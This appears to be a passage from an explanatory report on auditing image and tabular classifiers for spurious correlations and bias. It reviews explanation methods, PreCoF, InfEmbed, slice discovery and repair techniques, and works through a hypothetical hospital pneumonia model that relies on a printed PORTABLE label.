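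A classifier trained on squares and stripes would help with an unknown fault only if it could recognise a model that relies on something else, such as noise. The reported scores do not measure this. The experiment also had no human participants, so the claim that people can't see the differences rests on the researchers' own impression of the explanations. The earlier study is some evidence against that claim, because most heat maps from spurious models looked only weakly similar to those from sound models, even for images without the signal. But a person who can see that two maps differ may still not know which one comes from a faulty model.

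### Later experiments, and programs that suggest the fault

Later studies with people have not settled whether explanations help reviewers who do not know what fault to look for. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heat maps, draws more favourable conclusions from both studies by Adebayo and colleagues than they did themselves. It reports that heat maps weakly improved people's evaluations of spurious models in the 2020 study. For the 2022 study, it reports that heat maps helped people detect spurious correlations under some conditions, but that concept-based explanations helped more. These conclusions fit the gaps between the medians better than the word "ineffective" does.

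*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that heat maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models or predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. However, the sample was too small to detect slight improvements. The faulty models had learned from wrong labels, and the paper leaves spurious correlations to future work.

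Other researchers have changed the task so that people recognise a fault instead of thinking of it themselves. Participants in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) looked through the concepts used by two image classifiers and marked those that seemed irrelevant. These classifiers are designed to predict from concepts, so the list is part of the model and not a post hoc explanation. The instructions explained spurious correlations with the example of wolves in snow and told participants to look for concepts of this kind. For one classifier, the researchers had also added some possibly spurious concepts to the list. Because participants knew what kind of fault to look for and had a list to choose from, their success would not show that a blinded reviewer could find a fault without a list.

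When a model doesn't come with a list of concepts it could be wrongly relying on, a program might supply one. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a method that searches for objects, properties and activities that influence an image classifier but have no causal connection to its classes. The researchers applied it to a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text, and checked the suggestions by comparing the model's predictions on images with and without a suspected concept. In the cases they report, when the concept was present, the classifier was much worse at recognising what was in the picture and more likely to predict a class that was absent. This check matters more than the list because it tests whether the model uses the concept.

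*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies a similar approach to sound. A program cuts out the segments of a recording that explain the classifier's decision, and several audio-language models describe each segment. A language model then looks for concepts that recur in the descriptions. If a classifier for dogs' barking often relied on segments described as traffic noise, a person reading the results could see the problem without having suspected traffic. The researchers tested the method on data with and without planted correlations, which can reveal false alarms as well as correct detections. A person must still decide which of the recurring concepts are legitimate.

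An older method, SpRAy, groups heat maps from many images by similarity, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, the two kinds of map should fall into different groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy on data in which very few images broke the spurious pattern, as often happens with medical data, and reports that it struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex features. If nearly every pneumonia X-ray in the training set has a tag, the untagged ones, which would show the reviewer that the disease can occur without the tag, are too few to form a clear group.

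## Building explanations into an audit

An audit can use programs to search thousands of predictions for patterns that a person reading single cases might never find. People still have to judge whether a pattern is legitimate, because a program can't. The reviewer first writes down what would count as a fault. Programs then check the whole dataset for direct use of protected attributes, unequal outcomes and groups of errors, and people look at the cases these searches pick out. The reviewer tests each suspicion by changing only the suspected feature, and repeats the tests after any repair.

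A hypothetical hospital is considering a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the patient's age. It has 4,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and holds back half of them for later tests. Each half has 400 patients with pneumonia and 1,600 healthy ones. The model finds 340 of the 400 pneumonias and raises a false alarm for 160 of the healthy patients, so it is right 89% of the time.

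### Deciding what would be a fault

The reviewer should do this before she sees any results, because people can find a reason for almost any pattern afterwards, as the loan participants did when they decided that women's colleges were bad colleges. She also needs to choose her measure of fairness beforehand. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) cites a warning that a developer can hide discrimination by choosing a convenient measure. It also shows that whether a criterion is fair depends on the job, since height may be a reasonable criterion for hiring a firefighter, but for a chief executive it would just be a proxy for gender.

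The hospital writes down two rules. Healthy older patients should not get many more false alarms than healthy younger ones, and no prediction should depend on where or how the X-ray was taken. The second rule is broad so that it covers signals nobody has thought of yet.

### Checking every record

Since flip cases can be rare, a program should change the protected attribute in every record. The hospital's program sets every patient's age to 50 and reruns the model, and only 8 of the 2,000 predictions change. But the model wrongly flags 80 of the 400 healthy patients over 75 (20%) and only 80 of the 1,200 younger ones (7%). Since it hardly uses the recorded age, something in the images must be putting older patients at a disadvantage.

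Equal outcomes would not have shown that the model was fair either. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compared feature attributions for individuals and their closest counterparts in another group. On credit, income and mortgage data, models with fair outcomes overall still relied on different features for individuals than for their counterparts.

When the data are a table, PreCoF can suggest which feature is responsible for a gap. To look for direct discrimination, it counts each group's flip cases among people with an unfavourable prediction. To look for proxies, it removes that attribute, retrains the model, and tries changing each remaining feature j for everyone with an unfavourable prediction. For numerical features it tries the value at each tenth of the distribution, and for categories up to ten common values. CoF is the share of a group's unfavourable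 predictions that a change in j alone would reverse, and

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with five girls and five boys. A model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ, which applies to four girls and three boys. Changing school would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Changing IQ would reverse it for one boy and no girls, so IQ scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Hobby has the strongest correlation with gender but scores zero because the model doesn't use it. This is an advantage over comparing girls and boys who share a hobby, which would make hobby appear to explain the whole gap in this example.

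On real data about young offenders in Catalonia, the model would have made a better prediction for 7 of 28 foreigners if they had been locals, and the reverse never happened. After Goethals and colleagues removed foreign status, PreCoF picked out "national group", which carries much the same information. Removing that too reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 0.175 in the original model to 0.010, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With a model of people's incomes, PreCoF picked out marital status, but removing it only reduced the gap between men and women from 0.171 to 0.168, presumably because other features carried the same information.

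PreCoF has a serious limitation because it changes only one feature at a time. If a model scores a group so far below the cutoff that no single change would reverse its members' predictions, PreCoF finds few counterfactuals for them. In data on law students, nearly every feature appeared more often in the explanations for white students, because those with unfavourable predictions were closer to the cutoff. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model is fair. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, distinguish between asking whether an algorithm is biased against a group and asking which changes would alter one person's prediction. PreCoF adds up answers to the second question, so the reviewer still needs to measure the gap between groups separately.

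She should also check combined groups, since a model can treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average and still discriminate against Black women. PreCoF can check these groups if they are large enough. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of the field, describes another framework that ranks subgroups by how much bias it detects and summarises each one.

### Grouping errors by their cause

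PreCoF needs named features, which X-rays don't have. For images, a program can instead look for slices, groups of similar cases on which the model does badly. Most slice-discovery methods group images that a network represents similarly. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) aim to group errors that are "wrong for the same reason", which they define using influence functions.

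For each test image, one could list the influence of every training example on it. Two errors with similar lists have similar origins in the training data. The lists are as long as the training set, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses each one into a short vector μ, called an influence embedding. It chooses the vectors so that the estimated influence of training example z′ on test image z is

I(z′, z) = μ(z′) · μ(z)

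A standard clustering program, K-means, then groups test images whose vectors are close together. If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, two images tend to end up in the same group when this product is large:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here y is the true label, p the predicted probabilities and x the network's internal representation of the first image, and y′, p′ and x′ are the same for the second. Suppose the model gives two healthy patients a 90% probability of pneumonia. With pneumonia listed first, y − p is (−0.9, 0.9) for both, and the first bracket is 1.62. If the model gives a patient with pneumonia a 20% probability, y − p is (0.8, −0.8), and pairing that patient with either healthy patient gives a bracket of −1.44. False alarms and missed cases therefore tend to separate, and false alarms with similar internal representations tend to group together.

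The user can also set a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy, and the program will keep splitting groups until it finds one that meets both limits. The hospital asks for groups of more than 100 X-rays with accuracy below 50%. The program finds one group of 120 healthy patients, 72 of whom the model wrongly flagged.

Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks, but it shares the weaknesses of influence estimates in deep networks. A search for errors also cannot find a spurious signal that always predicts the right answer in the test data. The hospital's test data happened to include healthy patients whose X-rays resembled those of sick patients, so there were errors to find.

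### What people conclude from a group of errors

Somebody must now work out what the 120 X-rays have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this and, unlike most earlier evaluations, checked whether the participants' conclusions were true. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 everyday photographs and described the kind of photograph on which an object-detection network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from two slice-discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random samples of the network's errors.

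The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that object in general. 73% of the descriptions were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

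This is encouraging evidence for Domino, but it is less precise than it looks. The standard errors are calculated as if the descriptions were independent, although the same 15 people wrote all of them. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching photographs for each, so the results provide little evidence about rare groups, where faults can easily go unnoticed. An accuracy based on 15 photographs can also have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so some of the conclusions about individual descriptions are probably wrong.

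The study also shows how a slice can mislead. Participants' descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs from either method, compared with 9 of the random errors. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions from the two methods overall (61%). Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. A program might show someone 20 stop signs in snow that the model missed and leave out 200 that it detected. People also disagreed about what they saw. The three people who looked at each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, and three different descriptions for 30%.

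The hospital therefore shows three radiologists 20 X-rays from the suspicious group mixed with 20 from other healthy patients. Each radiologist writes down an explanation before talking to the others. One suspects the word PORTABLE, which bedside X-ray machines print in the corner of the image. Another suspects the wires of heart monitors, and the third mentions both.

Both suspicions hold up on the 2,000 X-rays the hospital held back. The model raises a false alarm for 90 of the 200 healthy patients with the printed word (45%), compared with 70 of the 1,400 without it (5%). For wires, the figures are 72 of 180 (40%) and 88 of 1,420 (6%). Johnson and colleagues would count both descriptions as correct. But X-rays of patients in bed often show both the word and the wires, so the model may be using only one of them.

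### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which one, the hospital edits the images of healthy patients and reruns the model.

| Change | X-rays edited | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the word PORTABLE | 200 | 90 | 14 |
| Cover a patch of the same size in another corner | 200 | 90 | 89 |
| Remove the wires | 180 | 72 | 70 |
| Add the word to X-rays without it | 1,400 | 70 | 560 |

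The word causes the model's prediction, and the wires only tend to appear alongside it. The patch in the other corner rules out the possibility that the model is reacting to the editing itself. Adding the word shows that it can cause false alarms even for patients who were never X-rayed in bed. The model probably learned to rely on the word because many of the pneumonia patients in its training data were too ill to leave their beds.

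Covering the word also shows why the false alarm rate was higher for older patients. False alarms fall from 80 to 27 among the 400 healthy patients over 75, and from 80 to 57 among the 1,200 younger ones. The rates are now 7% and 5%, so most of the gap arose because older patients were in bed more often, which made the word a proxy for age as well as a spurious signal.

### Repairing the model and testing it again

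The hospital covers the word in every training image, retrains the model, and covers the word in new images too. It then tests the model on the same 2,000 X-rays, which were not used in training.

| Patients | X-rays | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, word printed | 200 | 55% | 90% |
| Healthy, no word | 1,400 | 95% | 91% |
| Pneumonia, word printed | 240 | 98% | 83% |
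| Pneumonia, no word | 160 | 65% | 82% |
| All patients | 2,000 | 89% | 89% |
| Average of the four groups | | 78% | 86% |

Overall accuracy is the same before and after the repair, so it would not have revealed either the fault or the repair. The repaired model does worse on patients with pneumonia whose X-rays carry the word, because it can no longer use the word to recognise them. A hospital that looked only at this group would think the repair had failed.

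The reviewer should also repeat the other tests, because a retrained model may start to rely on the wires. Repairs can also make a disparity worse. When Goethals and colleagues removed gender from a model of pupils' grades, the gap in favourable predictions between boys and girls grew from 0.043 to 0.115. The girls had better grades on average, but more of them attended the school with the lower marks, and the model could no longer take gender into account.

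A printed word is easy to cover, but many signals have no clear edges. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five repair methods on these harder cases. In most of its datasets, 98% of the images in at least one class had one version of a planted signal and 2% had the other. There were only 800 images for training and 200 for choosing between repaired models. On tissue samples from two hospitals that use different stains, a model classified 99% of those 200 images correctly but only 55% of a balanced test set.

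Two of the five methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and Group DRO, give more weight to rare combinations of signal and class during training. DFR retrains only the last layer, while Group DRO retrains the whole network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the signal. P-ClArC removes this direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), redraws images until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if the model now predicts a smile but only the watermark is different, CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling".

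The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of signal and class for five of the nine datasets. "Both" means the signal was linked to both classes, and "one" means it was linked to only one.

| Task and signal | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark (both) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender (one) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
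| Cancer, hospital stain (both) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, hospital stain (one) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle maturity, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The counterfactual method did best on six of the nine datasets. But on one version of the cancer data it brought no improvement on average, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. So a reviewer can't assume that a particular repair has worked just because the method usually works.

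The comparison probably makes CFKD look better than it is. The teacher was another network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data without the spurious link. A hospital that had such data could use the teacher as its model. The researchers intended the teacher to stand in for a human expert, but they did not test whether experts would judge the redrawn images as accurately. One of the study's two researchers, Sidney Bender, also helped to develop CFKD. However, the other four methods also had an advantage, because in the main comparison they had information about which images contained the signal.

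In practice, someone has to supply that information. The researchers tried to get it from SpRAy, the program that groups heat maps, but it produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In one of these, SpRAy labeled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. In the cancer data, it grouped some images by a black bar across the picture that nobody had planted and that appeared in only one class. The researchers had to count this as a failure, but finding the bar would be useful to a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for.

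Choosing between repaired models was just as difficult, because the 200 images included only two of each rare combination. A model that gets such images right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such models would look perfect on that combination. Before the hospital relies on its retest, it should make sure the smallest group contains at least dozens of cases.

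### Checking the reviewers

If the radiologists had found nothing, the hospital would not have known whether the model was sound or the radiologists had missed the fault. It can find out by giving them two more models, one with a planted fault and one without, and not telling them which is which.

The 98-to-2 split is a convenient way to plant a fault. The hospital then has to confirm, by adding and removing the signal, that only one of the two models uses it. Both models should be about equally accurate on the cases that reviewers see, so that reviewers can't identify the faulty one by its accuracy. Reviewers should know that some models may be sound, and they should have to name the feature they suspect, since a vague objection could be a lucky guess.

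Suppose 12 radiologists review both models. Seven flag only the faulty one, one flags only the sound one, one flags both, and three flag neither. That makes 8 hits and 2 false alarms, each out of 12. Of the eight radiologists who flag exactly one model, seven choose the right one. If they were guessing, seven or more would choose correctly about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that they can detect this fault.

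A team is more likely than one person to notice a fault if its members work separately. If each radiologist has a two-in-three chance of noticing it, at least one of three will do so 96% of the time. The chance that at least one of them flags a sound model also rises, from 17% to 42%. That increase is acceptable in this audit because a false suspicion leads only to another round of edited images. The calculation assumes that the radiologists make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because a subtle signal is hard for all of them to notice. The hospital should also plant several kinds of fault, because someone who spots a printed word may still miss a slight blur.

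### Who supplies the explanations

A lender or vendor usually wants its model to pass the audit. It can make a biased model look fair by picking a convenient counterfactual, as with the refused loan applicant, or by choosing the explanation method, its settings or the cases it shows.

Goethals and colleagues designed PreCoF to try every feature and not stop at the first counterfactual it finds, so the developer can't choose which one appears. When they used an existing counterfactual program instead, it found the same general patterns but missed some cases of direct discrimination. Somebody still has to decide which values PreCoF tries and how to define the groups. An auditor should settle these choices before seeing the results.

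She should also choose the cases herself and run the model on them, after confirming that it is the same version the firm uses for real decisions. To flip attributes, compare groups and edit suspicious features, she only needs to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. She can measure direct discrimination this way too, but PreCoF's test for proxies involves retraining the model if it uses the protected attribute. She can't use InfEmbed or other methods based on influence functions without the vendor's help, so she should treat any groups of errors the vendor supplies as suggestions and test them on her own cases.
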